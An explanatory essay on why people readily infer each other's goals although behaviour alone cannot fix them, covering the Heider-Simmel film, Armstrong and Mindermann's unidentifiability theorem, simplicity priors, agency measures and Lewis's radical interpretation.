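# Why people infer each other's goals so easily when behaviour alone cannot reveal them

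## The puzzle of reading goals from behaviour

Goal inference is the everyday skill of working out what someone wants from what they do. A driver sees a pedestrian slow down at the kerb and assumes she wants to cross. A shopkeeper watches a customer run a finger along a shelf and assumes he is looking for a particular item. Psychologists study this skill in adults, infants and animals. Philosophers ask what justifies these conclusions, and AI researchers would like to build machines that can learn what people want by watching them.

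Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that all of a person's behaviour is consistent with any goal, if we can assume the person pursues it badly or strangely enough. Yet people still infer each other's goals, and they tend to agree on what those goals are.

### A film of two triangles and a disc

The classic demonstration of how readily people see goals is a film of about two and a half minutes, described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). It animates a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. The large triangle comes out of the rectangle and knocks against the small one while the disc moves inside. Later the large triangle follows the disc around the interior, the small triangle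 opens the door from outside, the disc comes out, and the two smaller shapes shut the large one in. It gets out, follows them twice round the rectangle, loses them, and strikes the walls until they break. In their own list of scenes, Heider and Simmel wrote that the triangles "fight", because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow.

They showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to "write down what happened in the picture". All but one described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically that a man has arranged to meet a woman, she turns up with another man, and the men fight. The exception wrote about a triangle entering a rectangle, but she too was calling the triangle "he" by the end.

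Another 36 women were told to treat the shapes as persons. Their answers show how far viewers agree about the agents' characters and aims, though they cannot show that people see agents unprompted. Thirty-five of the 36 called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. Thirty-three thought the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection, and 34 thought the large triangle broke the house in anger because the others had got away. They agreed much less about the reason for the fight. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, 11 saw plain bullying, and one saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late.

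Heider and Simmel made clear that movement alone does not reveal a motive. A disc that enters a rectangle might be hiding or looking for something, or another shape might have forced it in. Viewers decided it was hiding because a fight was going on nearby. A third group, of 44 viewers, watched the film backwards, and their interpretations varied widely. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories included a prisoner and his executioner, parents quarrelling over a child, and Man struggling with Fate. In the original film, the large triangle followed the two small shapes round the house, but in the reversed film they followed it. Four viewers said that the pair were chasing the triangle and five said that the triangle was leading them. Their choice matched the sort of person they took the triangle to be, such as a coward running away or a businessman showing clients a property.

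Later researchers have kept the method. *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) describes viewers of the original film as seeing rational agents "almost inevitably", and *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) tests AI models that take images as input on a set of animated triangles descended from that film.

### A woman walks past a tea stall

Suppose a woman walks past a tea stall and buys a coffee at the next one. Her *policy* is the complete rule that determines what she does in every situation, including when both stalls are open, when one is closed, when it rains and when the price doubles. A single walk shows a small part of her policy, and a lifetime of watching could at best show all of it. Her *reward function* gives each action in each situation a number according to how much she wants it. Her *planner* is whatever turns those wants into behaviour,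 including her intelligence, bad habits and blind spots. Armstrong and Mindermann write the relation as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. A planner and a reward function form a *compatible* pair if together they produce exactly the observed policy.

The natural reading is that she likes coffee and knows how to get it. Her behaviour also fits another pair, in which she dislikes coffee and has an *anti-rational* planner, one that always picks the worst option by her own preferences.

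| | Coffee | Tea | Nothing | What the planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes coffee, plans well | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | the highest number on offer |
| Dislikes coffee, plans as badly as possible | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | the lowest number on offer |

Both women buy coffee. If the coffee stall is closed, both buy tea, and if both stalls are closed, both go without. Asking them what they like does not help either. The woman who dislikes coffee would hate to have people press it on her, and she again does the worst thing for herself by saying that she loves it.

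This is a different problem from the ordinary ambiguity of behaviour, such as whether the woman likes the shade by the coffee stall or the man who runs it. That ambiguity is familiar in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the task ill-posed because many reward functions produce the same behaviour. But if the woman plans well, moving the awning or waiting for the man's day off can help an observer tell which she likes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that watching a perfect planner in enough different surroundings removes this kind of doubt. A change of surroundings may not, however, distinguish the two women in the table, no matter which change is tried. A quantity is *unidentifiable* when no amount of the available evidence can determine it.

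The woman who loathes coffee and always buys it is an implausible, extreme case of a common problem. People plan imperfectly, and what we should conclude about their wants depends on how they err. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed with the host's summary that to learn what people are trying to do, one has to learn how they try to do it. His example of a planner's bias was hyperbolic discounting, in which people value future things less than could plausibly be rational. A smoker may want the cigarette more than the extra years of life, or may want the years more but plan badly, and the two cases call for different kinds of help.

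An observer favours one pair because of a *prior*, meaning how likely the observer takes each hypothesis to be before seeing the evidence. In an example with invented numbers, an observer thinks that 99 people in 100 plan well and that one in 100 plans as badly as possible, and expects half of each group to end up at each stall. When the woman goes to the coffee stall, the observer rules out half of the good planners and half of the bad ones, and is now 99% sure that she likes coffee. A second observer, who starts out at fifty-fifty between good and bad planning, watches the same walk and ends at fifty-fifty on whether she likes coffee or loathes it. Both observers have learned which stall she goes to but nothing about how well she plans, so the first observer's confidence that she plans well comes entirely from the prior.

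### Shah's remark and the replies to it

Shah had stated the puzzle in November 2018, in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a survey of ways an AI system might learn a goal it could safely pursue from human behaviour. The theorem implies that nobody can tell fully rational from fully anti-rational behaviour, "yet we humans seem to do this easily", which he found one of its most perplexing features. He suggested that people might have built-in priors that connect behaviour with preferences, and that engineers could give AI systems the same ones. Candidates included the assumptions that regret is bad and that what people say and what they do should mostly point to the same preferences. Speech counts as behaviour in this framework, so the woman's statement that she loves coffee carries no special weight until somebody adds an assumption of that kind.

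A commenter on the post asked why Shah thought that people infer each other's goals easily. The commenter gave the example of two business owners, one trying to make a profit and the other trying to make a loss. The second is as bad as possible at making a loss, and so both make a profit. The commenter did not expect to be able to tell them apart, and rather doubted that there was any relevant difference between them.

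The commenter is surely right about the first part, that people have no knack for telling the two owners apart. The person who replied more or less grants this, saying they would conclude that such a story was false because they have "strong priors that people are optimizing for things they want". They are declining to consider the second owner rather than detecting him.

The doubt about relevance is harder to accept, because the difference between the two owners matters as soon as somebody tries to help them. A consultant who doubles both firms' profits helps one owner and harms the other. Shah is interested in the question because of cases like this, since an AI system that is meant to be better than people at getting what they want cannot simply copy what they do. The commenter could reply that a wish for losses is not a wish at all if it never shows in anything the owner does or says.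 Many people would agree, but that is a view about what it takes to want something, and it does not come from observing businesses.

The writer of the reply then restates the puzzle in what seems a better form. One could hypothesise a great many planners, yet "somehow humans just seize upon one". The writer claims not to know why, guesses at "a prior we're born with", and adds that people are often wrong, for instance when they assume other minds are like their own. In a further comment, the commenter suggests that people "simulate" one another on very similar hardware, with a fairly similar mind, and that this similarity acts as a strong prior. Psychologists and philosophers call the general idea simulation theory. As evidence, the commenter says that people have more trouble inferring the goals of those whose brains work in unusual ways, but cites no study.

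On both suggestions, the theorem holds and the observer supplies the missing assumption, but the two lead to different predictions. If people are born assuming that agents are roughly rational, they should apply that assumption to anything that looks like an agent, whatever is inside it. If they instead simulate other minds, they should read similar minds well and dissimilar ones badly, with errors that lean towards their own outlook. The 1944 film is compatible with both. Viewers quickly attributed aims to cardboard shapes, which suggests a general assumption, but they may just as well have imagined what they would be doing in a shape's place.

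Learning is the other obvious explanation, but the theorem limits how much it can explain. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how people judge each other's preferences and why those judgments so often agree. They answer that people must share priors "that are not learned from observations". These priors, which they call *normative assumptions*, are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A child who already assumes that adults are fairly competent can learn by watching them that many like coffee, but cannot learn the assumption itself that way. However, this argument covers only learning from other people's behaviour. A child also knows some of its own wants directly, sees how it acts on them, and might generalise from that to other people.

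### Speed, agreement and accuracy

"Easily" can mean that people infer goals quickly, that they agree on them, or that they infer them correctly. Each needs its own explanation, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The speed of these inferences needs explaining. The cognitive scientists Ullman, Baker and colleagues write of "snap judgments" about other people's goals, and note that even young infants can infer whether one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to get up a hill. The 1944 study doesn't show how quickly people make such judgments, since its viewers saw the film twice and had as long as they liked to answer. A prior explains part of the speed, because an observer who never considers anti-rational planners has far fewer possibilities to work through. But it can't explain all of it, because someone who assumes that the woman plans well must still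 work out which goal would have taken a good planner along her route, and in a complicated setting that could be a long calculation.

Heider and Simmel measured agreement between viewers, and shared priors do not fully account for it. The women who saw the film backwards presumably brought much the same assumptions as those who saw it forwards, yet they agreed far less, so the scene itself must supply cues that narrow the possible interpretations. But the viewers were all undergraduate women, and when half of a group sees two men fighting over a girl, familiar stories may explain some of the agreement. To test whether the agreement depends on shared stories, researchers need viewers who grew up with different ones. Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) set out to do this with a cross-cultural study, *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*.

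Their title also makes a claim about accuracy, and they describe the motion of whole bodies as a reliable and valid source of information about intentions. Heider and Simmel had deliberately set that question aside. Thirty-five of their 36 viewers agreed about the character of a cardboard triangle, which had none, so people can agree almost unanimously even when there is no fact to be right about. One could say that the viewers were right about what the film-makers had in mind, but they were not right about the triangle itself. Real people do have goals, so judgments about them can be accurate, but checking those judgments takes some access to the goal other than the behaviour being judged. Researchers ask people what they were trying to do, or give them a goal beforehand and trust them to pursue it. Both methods rely on the assumption that people mostly mean what they say and mostly try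 to do what they have agreed to do. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, but by the theorem, watching people could not have established it.

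## An agent with two buttons: the proof that behaviour does not fix a goal

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent, H, that is much simpler than the woman at the tea stall. H can press two buttons, B0 and B1, and somebody outside can press a third, X. H presses B0 every turn until the outsider presses X, which switches H to B1. Pressing X again switches it back. After a large number of turns, H shuts off. This is H's complete program, so an observer who has read it knows exactly how H will behave.

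It is still unclear what H wants, and Armstrong gives three natural answers. H may want B0 pressed as often as possible, in which case X is something like coercive brain surgery. H may want B1 pressed, in which case X frees it from annoying social obligations. Or X may change which button gives H pleasure, so H always does what it likes. A helper who can press X needs to know which answer is correct. If H wants B0, the helper should leave X alone. If H wants B1, the helper should press X once and then leave it. If X only changes H's tastes, the helper need not do anything.

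A commenter on the post thought that biology could settle what H wants. If H's evolutionary fitness falls whenever X has switched it to B1, then X has damaged H, and H probably wants B0. But this adds the premise that an agent wants roughly what serves its fitness. Armstrong and Mindermann, discussing a related idea, say that for human goals this is "certainly not the case".

### Three pairs that fit any behaviour

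H's behaviour depends only on whether the outsider has pressed X an even or odd number of times (zero counts as even), so its whole policy fits in two lines.

| Times the outsider has pressed X | What H does |
|---|---|
| Even | presses B0 |
| Odd | presses B1 |

Armstrong and Mindermann give three recipes that turn any policy into a compatible planner-reward pair, and they call the resulting pairs degenerate. The first uses a reward function, R_π, that gives one point for doing what the policy does and nothing for anything else. It combines R_π with a *greedy planner*, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The second reverses the sign of R_π and uses an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest reward. The third sets every reward to zero and uses an *indifferent planner*, which ignores the reward and follows the policy.

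| State and action | R_π | −R_π | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, B0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Even, B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, B0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, B1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| What the planner does | picks the highest number | picks the lowest number | follows H's policy whatever the numbers |

All three pairs press B0 in the even state and B1 in the odd state.

The R_π column is the same as Armstrong's story in which X changes H's pleasures. That story sounds reasonable for H, but for a person it means that she wanted to do everything she ever did, including her mistakes. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that follows up the theorem, gives the example of a friend who gets drunk and knocks over somebody's dresser, and on this reading the friend planned all of it.

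### Counting the pairs that fit

Suppose an observer has no opinion about how H plans and considers only two reward functions, R_π and its opposite. With two states and two buttons, there are four policies: always B0, always B1, H's own policy, and its reverse. A planner assigns one of these four policies to each of the two reward functions, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 planners. Each planner can be paired with either reward function, which makes 32 pairs. The observer gives every pair the same probability and then watches H in both states.

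A pair with R_π survives if its planner turns R_π into H's policy. The planner could turn −R_π into any of the four policies, because on this hypothesis H never had that reward. Four pairs with R_π therefore survive, and by the same reasoning, so do four with −R_π.

| What the planner would do with the other reward | If H's reward is R_π, its planner is | If H's reward is −R_π, its planner is |
|---|---|---|
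| The reverse of H's policy | always right | always wrong |
| H's policy again | indifferent | indifferent |
| Always B0 | right with R_π, half right with −R_π | wrong with −R_π, half right with R_π |
| Always B1 | right with R_π, half right with −R_π | wrong with −R_π, half right with R_π |

The observer has ruled out 24 of the 32 pairs, but the probability of R_π is now four in eight, the same one half it started at.

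Making the example bigger does not help. With k policies and n reward functions, each reward function has k^(n − 1) planners that fit the behaviour. Because this number is the same for every reward function, an observer who treats all planners as equally likely learns nothing about the rewards. But in the two-button example, an observer who is certain that H plans well has only two planner-reward pairs to consider. They predict different buttons, so a single press reveals the reward function.

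### The theorem and what ignorance costs

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Their proof, which they call trivial, uses the planner that turns every reward function into π. They also show that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour can therefore rule out a few planners, such as one that only ever presses B0, but it cannot rule out any reward function. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so collecting more data would not help.

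They regard the result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. In terms of probability, an observer who wants to know how well a reward function explains the behaviour has to work out

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p.

The last term says how likely each planner is. Watching the agent doesn't supply it, and without it the left-hand side has no value.

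This ignorance can lead anyone who acts on the agent's behalf to choose badly. The *regret* of a policy, or course of action, is the difference between the best possible score under the agent's true reward function and the score the helper achieves. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for AI systems that receive a corrupted reward signal, that for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible in that environment. Armstrong and Mindermann extend this bound to a helper who knows the agent's behaviour but not its planner.

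The bound follows from comparing a reward function R with its opposite, −R. Let M be the best score any policy can get under R, let m be the worst, and let v be the helper's score. Under R, the helper's regret is M − v. Under −R, the best possible score is −m and the helper gets −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. If R is the reward function with the widest gap between best and worst scores, M − m is the largest possible regret.

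Suppose a helper takes over H's buttons for ten turns. If the helper copies H, it gets the best possible score under R_π but falls ten points short of the best under −R_π. If it copies H for five turns and does the opposite for five, it falls five points short under either reward. No plan can guarantee a shortfall smaller than five under both.

A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound. After reading the reply, the reviewer still saw little novelty in it and advised them to emphasise their argument about simplicity more. That seems fair, since a result that assumes nothing about the planner is hardly surprising. A more interesting question is whether one mild, reasonable assumption would be enough to fix the goal.

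Some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is harmless. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so nobody needs to tell those versions apart. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for one standard model of a slightly random planner. But that result assumes the planner is known, so it does not help with the two coffee buyers. One buyer's planner and reward are both the negatives of the other's, and the two minus signs cancel in any environment.

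### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists constantly face theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* offers a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. The two theories make the same predictions, so no observation could favour one over the other, and keeping the angels would do no harm. Physicists drop them because they make the theory needlessly complicated.

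With preferences the choice does matter, because a helper needs to know more than what the person will do next. A commenter on the essay contrasts two theories of somebody's mistakes. In the first, he would rather not drink coffee but does so because of some limitation. In the second, his mistake is not taking heroin, because if he tried it he would be happy and act as if he wanted more. Both theories can predict his present behaviour perfectly, but a machine trying to correct his mistakes would do very different things depending on which one it used.

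Armstrong at first thought that a preference for simplicity might solve the problem. The standard formal measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a million random digits need a program about as long as the string. An observer who follows Occam's razor in this form would favour the compatible pair with the shortest program.

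Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest compatible pairs. The argument starts with the shortest program that outputs any compatible pair (p, R). One added instruction runs p on R to get the policy. Another turns the policy into a planner that ignores its input, and puts a zero reward next to it. The program now outputs the indifferent pair and is only slightly longer. The greedy pair needs a line that gives a point to any action matching the policy, and a search for the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs. If these additions never exceed c bits, every degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest compatible pair.

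The degenerate pair can be about as short as the sensible explanation, because it does not have to store a list of everything a woman does in a lifetime. It can contain the shorter account, "She likes coffee and mostly gets what she likes", use it to generate her behaviour, and then discard the part about liking coffee.

Reversing a sensible pair of planner p and reward function R takes even less code. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its opposite. If (p, R) fits a person's behaviour, then (−p, −R) fits it too, and its program is longer by two minus signs at most. So there is an account of the coffee drinker, almost as simple as the correct one, in which she hates everything she seems to enjoy.

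Both results depend on the language the programs are written in. A language could use the single character "0" for the sensible pair and require an enormous program for every other pair, in which case simplicity would pick out the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a *reasonable language*, one in which the short additions above really are short. In most ordinary programming languages, for instance, a simple loop finds the highest number. Armstrong and Mindermann give no figure for c, and ask only that it be one that "we feel is intuitively low enough".

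The NeurIPS reviewer objected to the corresponding constant in the submitted version. If it is large, "among the simplest" covers a vast number of pairs and the result means little. This objection has some force for the indifferent and greedy pairs, but much less for the reversed pair, because it is hard to think of a natural language in which a minus sign takes a long expression. An artificial language with a short word for the sensible pair doesn't really avoid the problem either, since its designer must already have known which pair was sensible. A mind that worked in such a language would find the right goals simple, but only because somebody, or evolution, had built it that way.

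Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well doesn't help. The greedy planner wastes time checking every possible action against the policy, but a modified planner can first check whether its reward is just a point for following some policy and, if so, run that policy directly. A rule that the planner and the reward must be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others, in whatever proportion the rule requires. Shah, who reposted Armstrong's piece in a series on learning values, finds the proof suggestive but notes that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every method engineers use to penalise complicated models.

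### Anchoring: a bias or a taste

These proofs show that simplicity fails to pick out the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that simplicity counts against that pair, because any pair that matches human judgement is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Proving this would require a formal definition of "sensible", which would itself solve most of the problem.

Their main example is anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence what people will pay. In experiments by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they offered for various goods. Psychologists treat this as one of the clearest biases, but it is harder to say what makes it a bias.

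Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman will pay $30 for a bottle of wine if she has just written down 88, and $20 if she has just written down 12. One explanation is that the wine is worth the same to her either way and the number distorts her judgement. Another is that she has an unusual taste and enjoys paying a price that echoes a number she has recently seen. Both explanations predict the same bids. To call the effect a bias, the observer has to assume that the number is irrelevant to how much she will enjoy the wine. Almost everybody would accept that assumption, but her bids can't confirm it. If she laughs at herself when somebody explains the effect, that settles the question only if the observer also assumes that her laughter is better evidence of what she wants than her bids are.

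Even then the observer does not know what the wine is worth to her. If it is worth $20, the high number made her overpay by $10. If it is worth $30, the low number made her refuse a fair price. It could also be worth $25, in which case both numbers biased her. Somebody who buys wine for her needs an actual figure, and needs one for other goods too, because anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also ask whether anybody could measure the bias in a single person, not just across a sample. A sensible pair has to contain answers to all these questions, which the degenerate pairs lack. The woman never loses anything under the greedy and indifferent pairs, and she loses one point at every step under the anti-greedy pair.

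A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested looking for self-defeating trades. For example, someone swaps an A and an E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A, ending up with the original A and one E fewer. Later the same person gives up an A for ten Es, so they evidently value Es. The earlier trades therefore look like a mistake, perhaps from a habit of ignoring small amounts. The commenter admits that this conclusion depends on a strong assumption, that the tokens are valuable only in themselves and the person gets nothing out of trading. Someone who enjoys haggling might willingly give up one E to make three trades.

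Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that judgements about rationality vary. In a 1984 study, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky reported in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People even report their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Choosing one account of a person's goals and biases over the others therefore takes information that her behaviour doesn't contain, including information about the person choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without finding one, which they call indicative but not a proof.

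This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't show how much extra information is needed. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour with no experiments of its own to support them. Even if the conjecture were false, the sensible pair would be about as simple as its reversed and degenerate rivals, so an observer relying on simplicity alone would still have no reason to choose it.

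### A simple goal and an effective planner

The most natural objection is that nobody relies on simplicity alone. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed also requiring that the reward function be simple in itself and that the person be good at achieving it, or at least much better than chance. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, because the reward R_π is as complicated as the person's whole behaviour, an anti-rational planner achieves nothing, and nobody can be better than chance at pursuing a reward of zero. But the commenter noticed that the rule tends to pick out simple side effects or means to an end. The commenter's example was "maximise entropy" (disorder), which people do very effectively by turning fuel and food into waste heat.

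Another participant described picking up a knife in the kitchen that morning. They could have made a sandwich or stabbed themselves in the stomach, and they made a sandwich. They argued that this was surely enough to rule out every theory in which they wanted to be stabbed, and that a decent collection of such examples would rule out most of the dangerous theories.

Armstrong agrees that a few obvious constraints exclude a great many reward functions, including the ones in his post, but he denies that they leave a safe or reasonable one. Rejecting any particular reward function takes at most one bit of information, but there are a huge number of them, and many are simpler than the one we want. In his view, someone who keeps adding clear examples until only the right reward function is left has written it by hand. He also says that nobody has stated the "natural" assumptions in enough detail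 to make inverse reinforcement learning work, and that he is attempting to do so in his own research programme.

The participant was not convinced, and asked whether a good set of examples might generalise, so that nobody had to write out the whole reward function. Armstrong doesn't really answer this in the exchange. But the sandwich is evidence against wanting to be stabbed only if people mostly do what they want, so the participant had assumed a planner before offering any example. Both accept that some assumption is needed but disagree about how much is enough, which the theorem does not determine.

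Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a measure of agency that turns the commenter's two requirements into mathematics. Her idea is that a goal explains behaviour when it is much easier to describe than any way of achieving it equally well. She considers every policy π′ that does at least as well as the agent's by a utility function U and a set of beliefs about the world ζ. The agent has a score of at least g if, for some choice of U and ζ, all these policies satisfy

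C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

C measures complexity, and D measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from a standard starting point, ζ₀. A good chess program would score highly because the rules for winning are short and any program that wins as often is long.

All the degenerate readings score about zero. The description of R_π contains the description of the policy, so using it saves nothing. If the reward is zero, or if the agent minimises its own reward, every policy, including the simplest, does at least as well as the agent's. H scores about zero on any reading because its program is so short. That seems right, because H does too little for goals to explain anything.

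The measure works because it counts only goals that the agent is good at achieving. This is a normative assumption, though a simple and modest one, so Kosoy has not refuted the theorem. She also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent agent has a more or less definite goal, meaning that if it scores highly by two different goals, the best policy for one is nearly the best for the other. A proof would answer much of Armstrong's worry about very capable agents. Kosoy came to think her formal statement of the conjecture was false, but she hoped another version would work.

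In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) consider a mouse that goes left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right. They work out what the mouse would do if it were optimising for getting the cheese, and score it by how well this predicts what it actually does. A policy can get the top score if it is the only policy at its level of competence, which can be true of the worst possible policy as well as the best. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would be just as predictable as one that always found it. A high score seems to show that the mouse's behaviour is organised around cheese, but to conclude that it likes cheese, the observer still has to assume that it is succeeding.

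### How much a known planner is worth

Skalse and Abate find that, once a planner is assumed, the behaviour of a noisily rational agent, which chooses better actions more often but not always, reveals almost everything an observer could want to know about its reward function in that environment. The reward functions that fit the behaviour all rank every possible policy in the same order. They differ only in ways that don't affect this ranking, such as whether the reward for completing a route comes at the end or in parts along the way. A perfectly rational agent reveals less, because it never shows which of two inferior options it would prefer.

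Some errors in the assumption about the planner also do little harm. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can misjudge how noisy the agent is and still get the ranking right. The observer will also identify the agent's best policies as long as the agent takes its best action more often than any other in each situation, even if its mistakes follow a quite different pattern from the one assumed. Fairly rough assumptions could therefore often be good enough in everyday life, where people usually buy the drink they prefer.

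Other mistakes are much more serious. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how heavily the agent discounts the future, or about what the agent's actions lead to, the inferred reward function can be very far from the true one. Shah's smoker is an example. The observer also can't safely use the inferred reward function in a new environment. If the world responds to actions differently there, however small the change, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well will differ as much as possible. These worst cases don't show that inferences usually go so badly, but Skalse and Abate find that most of their analysis still holds when they add assumptions about which reward functions are likely.

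Armstrong and Mindermann also consider an observer who can see how the agent reaches its decisions, not just what it does. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, three kings and two tens. Only the other pair of tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and two goals that are exact opposites in this hand could explain why. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot and believe, from his manner, that she will probably lose.

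Her decision procedure could show which is right. She wants the money if it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, and she wants Bob if it estimates them from his behaviour and calls when they are below one half. But this only works if the observer knows which part of the procedure stands for "the chance of winning" and which for "Bob's behaviour", and the parts of a brain are not labelled. The paper adds that in practice one would find out what Alice wanted by watching her on other occasions, such as when she knew Bob's cards. Doing so already requires many normative assumptions.

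### The priors that people must share

Human observers agree about each other's goals, which would happen only by luck if they started from unrelated assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people share priors they did not learn from observation. The argument about complexity implies that these priors include more than a preference for simple explanations.

The step from agreement to shared priors seems sound, but it is in some tension with the rest of the paper. In arguing for its conjecture, the paper stresses how much judgements of rationality differ, between Americans and Indians and even within one person on different days. Here it relies on how often such judgements agree. The two claims are compatible if people share a rough assumption, that others mostly try to get what they want and mostly succeed, but differ on what exactly counts as a mistake. That assumption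 is enough to conclude that a woman who keeps buying coffee likes it, but not to decide whether $20 or $30 is the true value of a bottle of wine to somebody who has just written down a number, and people agree less easily on questions like that.

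## Lewis's Karl: what an interpreter has to assume

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis tried to write down the assumptions people share about each other, four decades before Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share such assumptions. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl: how each particle in his body moves, what light and sound reach him, his whole history, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. From these facts alone, the interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means.

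This is much more evidence than a policy, since it includes Karl's brain as well as his behaviour. But Lewis was asking what makes it true that Karl wants one thing and not another, not how anyone could find out in practice. He used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise that question. He assumed that the physical facts settle the answer as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls cannot differ in what they want.

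### Six constraints on a reading of Karl

Lewis thought that common sense contains a theory of persons, "a mass of platitudes" about how beliefs, desires and meanings relate to each other, to what people sense and to what they do. An interpretation of Karl is correct if it more or less fits that theory. Lewis drew six principles from it, and said that some might be redundant and others might be missing. In his examples Karl's language looks like pig Latin, so Karl shouts "Ionlay!" when he sees a lion.

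| Principle | What it requires | A reading it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants what he ought to, by the interpreter's lights | Karl has lived among snow all his life and thinks it is black |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | Karl raises his arm although he sees every reason to keep it down |
| Truthfulness | Karl and his neighbours try to speak truly, and expect it of each other | "Ionlay!" means that there is no lion about |
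| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of Karl's sentences | Each sentence has a meaning unrelated to the meanings of its words |
| Manifestation | Karl is normally disposed to say what he believes | Karl disbelieves everything he says, with no motive for deceit |
| Triangle | Karl's attitudes stay the same whichever language describes them | Karl believes that snow is white in English but not in his own language |

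Rationalization excludes the anti-rational planner. The woman who loathes coffee but always buys it breaks this principle with each purchase, and she also breaks Manifestation by saying that she loves coffee.

Lewis thought these principles partly define belief and desire, rather than being a guess about people that is probably right. On his view, nothing counts as a set of beliefs and desires unless it roughly fits the common-sense theory. The theory also makes the empirical claim that nearly every human being has such a set. A whole species of anti-rational coffee-haters would then be more than improbable, because whatever state regularly sent its members to the coffee stall would be what we call liking coffee.

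Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds, because the definition serves as a normative assumption and nobody learned it by watching Karl. But here the assumption comes from the meaning of the word "want", so anyone who uses the word has already accepted it.

The standard of rationality is also modest. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* defends Lewis against what Elliott considers common misreadings. It distinguishes ideal rationality from the "near-enough" kind that Lewis thought common sense expects of people. A smoker who plans badly still has desires, as long as most of what she does makes sense.

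### How belief and desire trade off

Lewis hoped to state Rationalization in terms of decision theory. At any given moment, Karl should take the available action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values he puts on the possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely he thinks it is. The interpreter knows neither the values nor the likelihoods, and because they are multiplied together, a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

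Suppose Karl takes an umbrella to work, and carrying it is one unit of bother. Let p be the probability he gives to rain, and w how many units of bother he would accept to avoid getting wet. Taking the umbrella makes sense whenever p × w is greater than 1. He may mildly dislike getting wet (w = 3) and think the chance of rain is one in two, or he may dread it (w = 30) and think the chance is one in twenty. The product is 1.5 in both cases. He may even love getting wet and believe the umbrella leaks so badly that it will soak him.

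Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-reward pairs hide this problem because the planner includes the agent's beliefs. Even an observer who is certain that Karl is rational doesn't know his planner without knowing what he thinks his actions will lead to. Assuming Karl is rational therefore rules out the anti-rational planner but doesn't reveal his goal.

More observation helps to some extent. If Karl leaves the umbrella at home whenever the forecast is good, he probably isn't using it to get wet. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis therefore required an interpretation to make sense of what Karl would do after any evidence he might receive, not just of one act. Elliott points out that Karl may be afraid of clowns even if no circus ever comes to town, because he would run if he saw one.

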